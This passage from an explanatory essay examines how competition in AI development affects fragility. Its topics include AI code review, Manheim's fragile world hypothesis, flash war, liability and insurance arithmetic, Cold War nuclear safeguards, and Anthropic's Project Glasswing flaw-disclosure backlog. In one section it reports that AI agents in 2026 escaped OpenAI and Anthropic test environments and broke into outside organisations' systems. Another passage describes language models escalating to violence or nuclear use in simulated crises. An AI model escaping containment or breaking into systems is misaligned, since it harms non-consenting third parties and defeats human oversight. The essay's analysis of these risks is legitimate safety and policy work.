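We also can't infer much about fragility from a steady rate of reversals, because fragility concerns rare, large failures more than everyday mistakes. Taleb and Douady's test would check whether the extra damage in the company's busiest months was greater than the damage avoided in its quietest. That would require records of serious incidents, which the study did not use. By the end, AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes and reviewing most of them. Nobody has measured whether the writing and reviewing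 tools have the same blind spots. If they do, they are a shared part that could fail everywhere at once.

The study gives no evidence that a competitor caused the strain on reviewers. The target came from inside the company, and output barely changed when the officer announced it. Output rose later, as each developer started using AI and then used it more. The tools therefore seem to have mattered more than the pressure. A company without rivals could have faced the same backlog if it had bought the same tools.

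*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at 224 organisations that develop AI, which are closer to the race itself. People reviewed about 80 percent of the code changes that showed no trace of AI, and this rate hardly moved after early 2024. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for the others. Since it fell for both, AI authorship can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers may have been short of time, or AI may have written some of the code that showed no trace of it.

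Other findings suggest that quick approval is not always careless. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), developers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but those from four of the five agents also drew more comments. The pattern differs between settings. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review.

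Automated review has not clearly solved the problem of having too much code to review. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt AI reviewers because they already have this problem, but the paper's survey results do not show that using them solves it.

### AI agents that broke out of their tests

In the accidents of 2026, AI agents got out of the environments where OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training them, so releasing the models later would not have prevented the harm. A test environment with a small gap may be safe enough for a weak agent that never finds it, but a stronger agent can find the gap and do much more once outside. The harm from the same mistake grows with the agent's ability, so a developer that improves its models faster than its test environments becomes more fragile without making any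 new mistakes.

Both firms resumed the paused work within weeks, so they seem resilient to accidents of this size. But their quick recovery did not reduce the harm to the organisations whose systems the agents broke into, and those organisations had not agreed to take part in the tests.

It is unclear whether competition caused the accidents. People also make configuration errors in laboratories that have no competitors. The two rivals had similar accidents within months of each other, perhaps because both were hurrying, or perhaps only because both had begun to run similar tests on similarly capable agents. OpenAI added its costly new monitoring after the first accidents. A firm in a close race has a reason to delay such an expense, but only internal evidence could show that OpenAI delayed it.

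### Dependence and the fragile world

Society can become fragile even if every product works well. In *The fragile world hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He presents this as an addition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, in which some future invention devastates civilisation by default. In Manheim's version, inventions that are harmless individually can devastate civilisation in combination.

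Part of his reasoning is arithmetic. Suppose a service stops if any one of its parts fails, and each part has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. With N parts, the chance that the service stops that year is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 9.6 percent for 10 parts and 63 percent for 100, even though no part has become less reliable.

Manheim gives the example of farming. A family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If one farmer's plough broke, a neighbour's probably still worked, so the farmer could often borrow it. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised chips, and distant computers that schedule irrigation. A failure in any of these can hit thousands of farms at once. The paper records and hand-operated valves that might have served as backups gradually disappear. Manheim thinks the danger is probably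 not critical yet.

Manheim's hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and he says it fails if any is wrong. At least one essential system, such as food or transport, must continue to gain efficiency at the expense of resilience. Growth must not produce so much wealth that spare capacity becomes cheap. And some weaknesses must remain hard to find before they cause a failure. Modern computer networks are the best counterexample, because engineers designed them to survive the loss of individual machines. He replies that such designs protect against the failures engineers expected but can still be fragile to others.

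Racing bears most directly on the second assumption. New wealth could pay for backups, but not if rivals spend it all trying to overtake each other. Competition also encourages organisations to save time by removing people from decisions, and those people could have improvised when a machine failed. Still, the farmer who buys automatic irrigation is usually trying to cut costs and would often do so without any race, so ordinary price competition explains this case better than an arms race does.

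AI could increase this dependence much faster than farm machinery did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that many smaller harms from AI could weaken economic and political institutions until some event triggers a collapse. That event need not be unusually large, because by then society has lost its capacity to absorb it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes from Perrow's work that if AI turned the whole world into one complex and tightly coupled system, people should expect catastrophic failures by default. Neither argument shows that the world has reached this point, and firms could prevent it by maintaining alternatives that work.

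### Crisis stability and "flash war"

Two armed rivals have crisis stability if neither gains much by attacking first when it fears that the other is about to attack. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if its rival struck first, 60 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither attacked. Striking first is the better choice only if the country thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above 60 percent.

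Now suppose a new weapon could destroy most of the rival's forces before they left the ground, so that striking first would do the country only 20 units of harm. The country does better to strike if it puts the chance of attack above 20 percent. A false alarm that convinced its leaders the chance was 30 percent would not have started a war before, but now it could. The rival can work this out too, which gives it another reason to expect an attack and to strike first. A small shock can therefore do enormous harm, even though neither army has become weaker.

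Forces that can survive an attack and retaliate make the relationship less fragile. If the side that strikes first would still lose 95 units, the threshold rises to 95 percent. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the United States and the Soviet Union moved from seeking an advantage in using nuclear weapons first to relying on assured retaliation.

AI could weaken stability by speeding up decisions. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Paul Scharre warned of a "flash war", named after the "flash crashes" that automated trading can cause. Two automated forces might escalate a clash before people could intervene, with no equivalent of the stock market's circuit breakers to stop them.

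Armed forces already automate some decisions that people would make too slowly. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had air defences that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once the crew switches on automatic mode. Scharre expects such automation to spread to much of the battlefield, probably over several decades. American Patriot air-defence systems fired on friendly forces in a couple of incidents in 2003, so these systems can make deadly mistakes even without an automated opponent.

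In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Scharre asks what an AI system would have done in Petrov's place. Developers could not train it on real examples of a surprise nuclear attack, because there are none, and AI systems often perform badly in situations unlike their training data.

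Petrov's judgement also shows how much can depend on one person, since another officer might have reported the attack as genuine. Replacing people with AI could remove some mistakes and add others. But copies of the same AI system would tend to make the same mistake, whereas a second officer might have disagreed with the first.

Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated to some degree at the start, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or even nuclear weapons. A later experiment with 12 newer models found similar behaviour, and better reasoning did not prevent it. These were games with models that developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence about how a military would use AI. But they suggest that better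 reasoning does not automatically make models more restrained.

AI could also make war less likely. Satellites and intelligence allowed the United States to see Russia preparing to invade Ukraine in 2022, and AI could make surprise attacks harder by detecting such preparations sooner. In Ukraine, drones have made it difficult for either army to gather troops for an assault without being seen. On the other hand, a government can count a rival's tanks but can't measure the quality of its software, so two governments might each believe they would win. Scharre sees good arguments on both sides.

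Competition would be a direct cause of a flash war. Scharre says that senior American officers want to keep humans in control. They would feel pressure to give up that control if they feared that a faster enemy would win, even with machines that made worse decisions. Without a rival, most of the reason for such speed would disappear, unlike in the cases of the farmer's irrigation system and the software company's backlog. But no flash war has happened, and the pressure Scharre describes might be weaker than commanders' reluctance to trust a machine they cannot stop.

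## Whether a competitor can become less fragile and stay in the race

Requiring human approval for every attack slows a military force, and another month of testing delays a developer's product. Many commanders and developers argue that speed decides the race, so a competitor that slows down to become more robust will lose to one that doesn't. If they are right, nobody can become much less fragile without dropping out.

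### Whether robustness loses the race

A firm can add some safeguards without delaying a launch, such as by buying spare servers or hiring more security staff. It can also do some of its testing after the launch. Jin and Lee recommend that developers continue controlled stress tests once systems are in use, in simulations or on a small scale, where they can recover from failures and learn from them. Testing after launch can't protect against faults that do irreversible harm on the first day.

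When a regulator has to approve a product, the delay depends partly on how many reviewers it has. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency's median review time for a new drug was 26.6 months before a 1992 law charged drug companies fees to pay for reviewers. After that law and later reforms, it fell to about 9.9 months, even though the agency was approving more drugs. But companies spend years on clinical trials before the review starts, so faster reviews remove only part of the delay that safety requirements cause.

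Fragility also slows a firm down. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 stopped some of its training for 25 days in all. Suppose a firm has a 50 percent chance of a 25-day stoppage and could halve that chance with five days of work on its test environments. The work would save 6.25 days on average, so even a firm that cared only about speed should do it. If the work took ten days, speed alone would not justify it.

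Speed also matters less in some markets than in others. Lux Capital's *The AI Arms Race That Wasn’t*, an early newsletter about chatbots, argues that most users stop caring about improvements once a product is "good enough". Competition over ability has intensified since then, but the point still holds for simple uses. Where failures are easy to trace, a competitor can also lose because it was less careful. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing it of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year later, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

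*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually tell who made it, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute what harm social media does, so users have less reason to leave a platform for a safer one. Buyers will therefore pay for reliability in some AI products but not all.

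Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the country that deploys an unsafe system suffers most of the accidents, so governments have no obvious reason to compete by lowering safety standards. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race in nuclear power. They exclude military AI and cyberattacks from this argument. The 2026 incidents suggest another exception, because an AI agent that escapes from a test can break into a computer in any country.

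### What a month of lead is worth

Suppose hardening a model would shorten a developer's lead by one month, which the developer values at 10 units, and would cut the chance of a serious failure by 5 percentage points. The developer would lose 100 units in a failure, so hardening would reduce its expected loss by only 5 units, and it would decline. If liability law raised its loss from a failure to 300 units, hardening would reduce its expected loss by 15 units, and it would accept. Society as a whole would lose 1,000 units in a failure, so hardening would reduce society's expected loss by 50 units.

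| Loss from a failure | Average saving from hardening | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| **100 (the developer's own loss)** | 5 | Half a month |
| **300 (its own loss with liability)** | 15 | One and a half months |
| **1,000 (the loss to society)** | 50 | Five months |

The developer accepts a one-month delay once its own loss exceeds 200 units, so the law can change its decision without making it pay for all the harm. It would still refuse a two-month delay that reduced the risk by the same amount. The last row uses the developer's loss from each month of delay. Society's loss might be smaller, since a rival gains much of what the developer loses, or larger, if people badly need the product.

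A closer race weakens the case for hardening. If fear of a rival doubled the value of a month to 20 units, liability of 300 would no longer be enough to justify it. But if a law made every rival harden its models at the same time, nobody would lose any lead, and saving 5 units could be reason enough.

Liability works only if the developer can pay. If it owns just 150 units, its owners can't lose more than that, so hardening saves them at most 7.5 units a year on average, and they decline to do it. Compulsory insurance could solve this. Suppose the law required the developer to carry 300 units of insurance, and its insurer believed that hardening would cut the yearly chance of failure from 10 to 5 percent. A premium that just covered the average claim would fall from 30 units to 15, so the developer would save 15 units a year even if nothing ever went wrong.

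However, the insurer would have to know whether the hardening had worked, and there have been too few serious AI accidents to calculate a premium with confidence. The largest accidents could also bankrupt the insurer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear power stations to carry insurance but caps their liability, which leaves the public with much of the risk of the worst accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the cause of an injury can be hard to establish, and that the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones.

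### Private and shared fragility

A competitor can reduce its private fragility by changing its own products or organisation, for example by testing more or keeping backups. Shared fragility comes from something competitors have in common, such as a power grid, software they all use, or the danger of a war between them. No competitor can remove it alone, and each may gain too little to try to reduce it.

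Suppose five developers all use the same free software library. If it fails, each of them loses 100 units. An audit would cost 15 units and cut the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. It would save each developer 5 units on average, so none of them would pay for it alone, although together they would save 25. A developer that did pay would also protect its four rivals, which could spend their money on developing faster.

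Liability does little to solve this. The volunteers who wrote the library usually can't pay damages, and a developer can blame them for the failure. The five developers could share the cost of the audit, or a government could pay for it. Neither would require the developers to slow down. Reducing shared fragility therefore takes cooperation, but not always a joint limit on speed.

Sometimes a competitor can reduce its own part of a shared danger. The nuclear arms race is the best historical example.

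### Submarines and warhead locks

In the 1950s most American nuclear bombers were at airfields that the Soviet Union could find and attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued that deterrence depended on what a country could still do after a surprise attack, contrary to the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. The surviving bombers would need to receive an order, reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy their targets.

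Suppose a country has 1,000 bombers, and at each of these four steps, 80 percent of the bombers still remaining after an attack get through. If 800 survive the attack, about 328 complete all four steps. If only 100 survive, about 41 do. A large but exposed force can therefore be a weak deterrent. Wohlstetter thought fixing this would take sustained effort and hard choices.

The United States put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, which began patrols in 1960. A government that expects its missiles to survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is false, which makes its rival safer too. But American submarines did not protect Soviet missiles, so Soviet leaders still had a reason to launch early until they had built forces that could survive.

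In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. A thief or a disobedient soldier could not use a weapon without the code. Members of Congress had worried about American warheads on allied bases with few American guards. By easing that worry, the locks probably made it easier to keep the weapons in Europe, where the United States wanted them for its competition with the Soviet Union.

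The race continued all the while, with the world's stockpile growing from roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1962 to about 70,000 in 1986. The United States did not have to leave the race, or even slow down, to make its forces less likely to start a war by mistake.

These measures had drawbacks. A submarine is an expensive way to carry a missile, and some officers feared that locks would delay retaliation. The US Navy went without coded locks on its submarine missiles for decades. Some protective measures also created new dangers. In the 1960s the United States kept bombers with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. One crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium. The flights had made US forces less fragile to an attack but more fragile to an accident, and the United States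 ended them after the Greenland crash.

One objection is that safer weapons prolong a race. If people believe the weapons are safe, they put less pressure on their governments to give them up, and governments that worry less about accidents may build more. The growth in warheads after 1962 is consistent with this, but arsenals had also grown rapidly before the locks existed, and nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without them.

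Forces that are harder to destroy can also help end a race. A government whose missiles would survive an attack has less to fear if its rival cheats on a limit, so it can accept one more easily. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when both had forces that could survive an attack. If a race would otherwise end in war, it is also better to prolong it.

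A safeguard's effect can also change over time. Early submarine missiles made a first strike less tempting, but later ones were accurate enough to threaten the other side's silos, so they could also be used in a first strike.

AI developers may have less room for such precautions. By the 1960s the United States had so many warheads that a few more made little difference, so it could spend on protection without falling meaningfully behind. An AI developer that thinks every month counts would expect to lose ground if it spent time on precautions.

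### One tool for attackers and defenders

Developers can give defenders early access to an AI model that finds software flaws. The defenders can then repair some flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations but not to the public. In one month, the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

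In August Anthropic began using a later model, Mythos 5, to scan the code of business customers, who receive the results but cannot use the model directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had committed $35 million in credits to securing open-source software. OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak.

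Staged access did not take either firm out of the race. Anthropic found a way to sell its model's findings without selling the model, so it could earn back part of the cost of safety. IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026) noted that some sceptics regard talk of a model too dangerous to release as marketing, but a restriction that is good publicity can also protect people.

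A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they repair flaws before attackers catch up. Suppose the defenders' model finds 1,000 serious flaws, engineers repair 100 a month, and attackers get an equally capable model after four months. The attackers can then look for the remaining 600. Doubling either the head start or the rate of repair would leave only 200.

A head start may be short, because the best open-weight models trailed the leaders by only about three months in late 2025. Researchers who report a flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing it, which would use up almost all of that time. The fix then has to reach every computer that runs the software. For reasons like these, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group quoted by IT Brew, warned that attackers would gain more than defenders in the near term.

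### Whether repair keeps up with discovery

The best public figures are for open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws it has reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project and are often volunteers. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list message that quotes the dashboard.

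| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Flaws patched** | 97 | 629 |
| **Share patched** | 6% | 12% |
| **Reported but not patched** | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

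Reporting is also slow. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent of those to be real. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how much it can report.

The backlog somewhat overstates the danger, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an independent check and may include false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe security flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). They confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. But false alarms also take time maintainers need for real repairs. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they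 were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to report more slowly.

VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counted only 217 repairs, a figure repeated in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why this differs from Anthropic's total of 629. Anthropic's detailed ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while the total includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The total is the better measure of repair, but neither figure includes flaws that Anthropic's partners found and fixed in their own products. Outsiders have also had few chances to follow progress. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic did not update the ledger between May and early September.

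Companies seem to repair their own software faster than volunteers repair open-source projects. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also reported that business customers had used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported in open-source projects. Anthropic says the businesses were faster because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. These figures come from a company that sells the tools, and the two groups of flaws may differ in difficulty. But the figures fit the distinction between private and shared fragility, because a business gains directly from fixing its own product, while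 a volunteer does unpaid work that protects strangers.

It is too early to tell whether attackers or defenders have gained more. VulnCheck found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders reached the flaws first, or that attackers did not yet have comparable tools. The rise in duplicate findings is more worrying, since VulnCheck's count from the ledger went from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If other defenders can find them, attackers probably can too.

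Paying maintainers, and paying people to check reports of flaws before maintainers see them, would help shared software more than an even better tool for finding flaws. A developer that funds this work also makes its rivals safer, which is why Anthropic's $35 million is unusual. However, credits buy AI services rather than volunteers' time.

### Defensive acceleration and differential development

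Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader version of the same strategy in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His "defensive acceleration" means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking information. He argues that where defence is easy, people have less need for a powerful central authority to protect them. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent. A firm that sells protective technologies can follow his advice and still compete as hard as it likes.

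But many technologies are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders only if they repair the flaws faster than attackers can use them, and attackers could be using the same model within months. Defences may also come too late. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, considered what to do if superintelligence came within a few years. He proposed stronger liability and, as a collective fallback if that was not enough, the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

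*Differential Technology Development* (Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) is more explicitly about timing. It recommends bringing forward technologies that reduce the risks from other technologies, and delaying risky ones where possible. A helpful technology might make a dangerous one safer, protect people from its misuse, or serve as a less dangerous substitute.

Suppose a tool for designing viruses will appear in five years and a good defence against them in eight. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent in each unprotected year, the risk over those three years is 5.9 percent. Developing the defence one year sooner would cut it to 4.0 percent, even if nobody delayed the tool. One government or charity could pay for this without its rivals' consent. Faster safety research also reduces how much firms lose by slowing down together.

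The strategy depends on predicting what each technology will do, and even safety research can speed up the race. Developers train models on human judgements of their answers partly to make them less harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that such methods have been instrumental in turning language models into commercial products. Researchers who improved these methods reduced some risks but also gave firms more reason to race. Work that only a defender would want, such as stockpiling masks or storing paper copies of essential records, is less likely to backfire.

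### Resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would put less effort into predicting technologies and more into surviving whichever ones arrive. They group resilience policies into four kinds. Governments can strengthen institutions such as the free press and build up their own technical expertise. They can also fund early-warning systems and specific defences, and protect whistleblowers. The two think these measures would help however AI develops. The fourth kind would spread AI more widely, through competition, openly available models and several regulators instead of one.

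Critics oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because many products would then depend on the same few models. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on secrecy would also be unprepared if a thief published a model's weights. This is a fair criticism of staged access, which leaves out small organisations that may need protection most. The criticism would be more persuasive if defenders could repair flaws as quickly as AI finds them.

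Narayanan and Kapoor concede that spreading AI more widely could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend doing it cautiously, while being ready to change course. But nobody can take back an openly released model, so a government might discover its mistake too late. Resilience also helps little against harm that allows no recovery. These objections apply mainly to the fourth kind of policy. The case for the others remains strong, and any competitor can support them without slowing down.

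### Whether deregulation buys a lead

Some governments have concluded that regulating their own developers would let a rival win the race. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and the lead brings more security than the missing safeguards would have provided.

His evidence against a lasting lead is that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity as China at the time. But when two models approach the maximum score on a test, the gap shrinks even if one is still much better at harder tasks.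 Epoch AI's later estimate is more informative. It puts the lead at seven months, which is short but not negligible.

His evidence that rules cause little delay is mixed. Financial firms that tested products under supervision in a British scheme took 40 percent less time to be authorised, but they may have been better prepared than other firms. He also cites a survey in which investors said clear regulation would help the market grow, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI.

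One of Abiri's own examples supports the other side. To show that China also regulates AI, he mentions that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months. A similar delay in the United States would use up most of a seven-month lead.

Abiri accepts that giving up safeguards might be rational if a year's lead brought a decisive advantage. So his case depends on his claim that deregulation makes a country less secure overall, for example by letting more people use AI to design biological weapons. That claim is plausible for rules aimed at such dangers, like a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which need not delay AI developers. For rules that do delay them, a government worried about its lead could hire more reviewers and set them a deadline before it considered abolishing the reviews.
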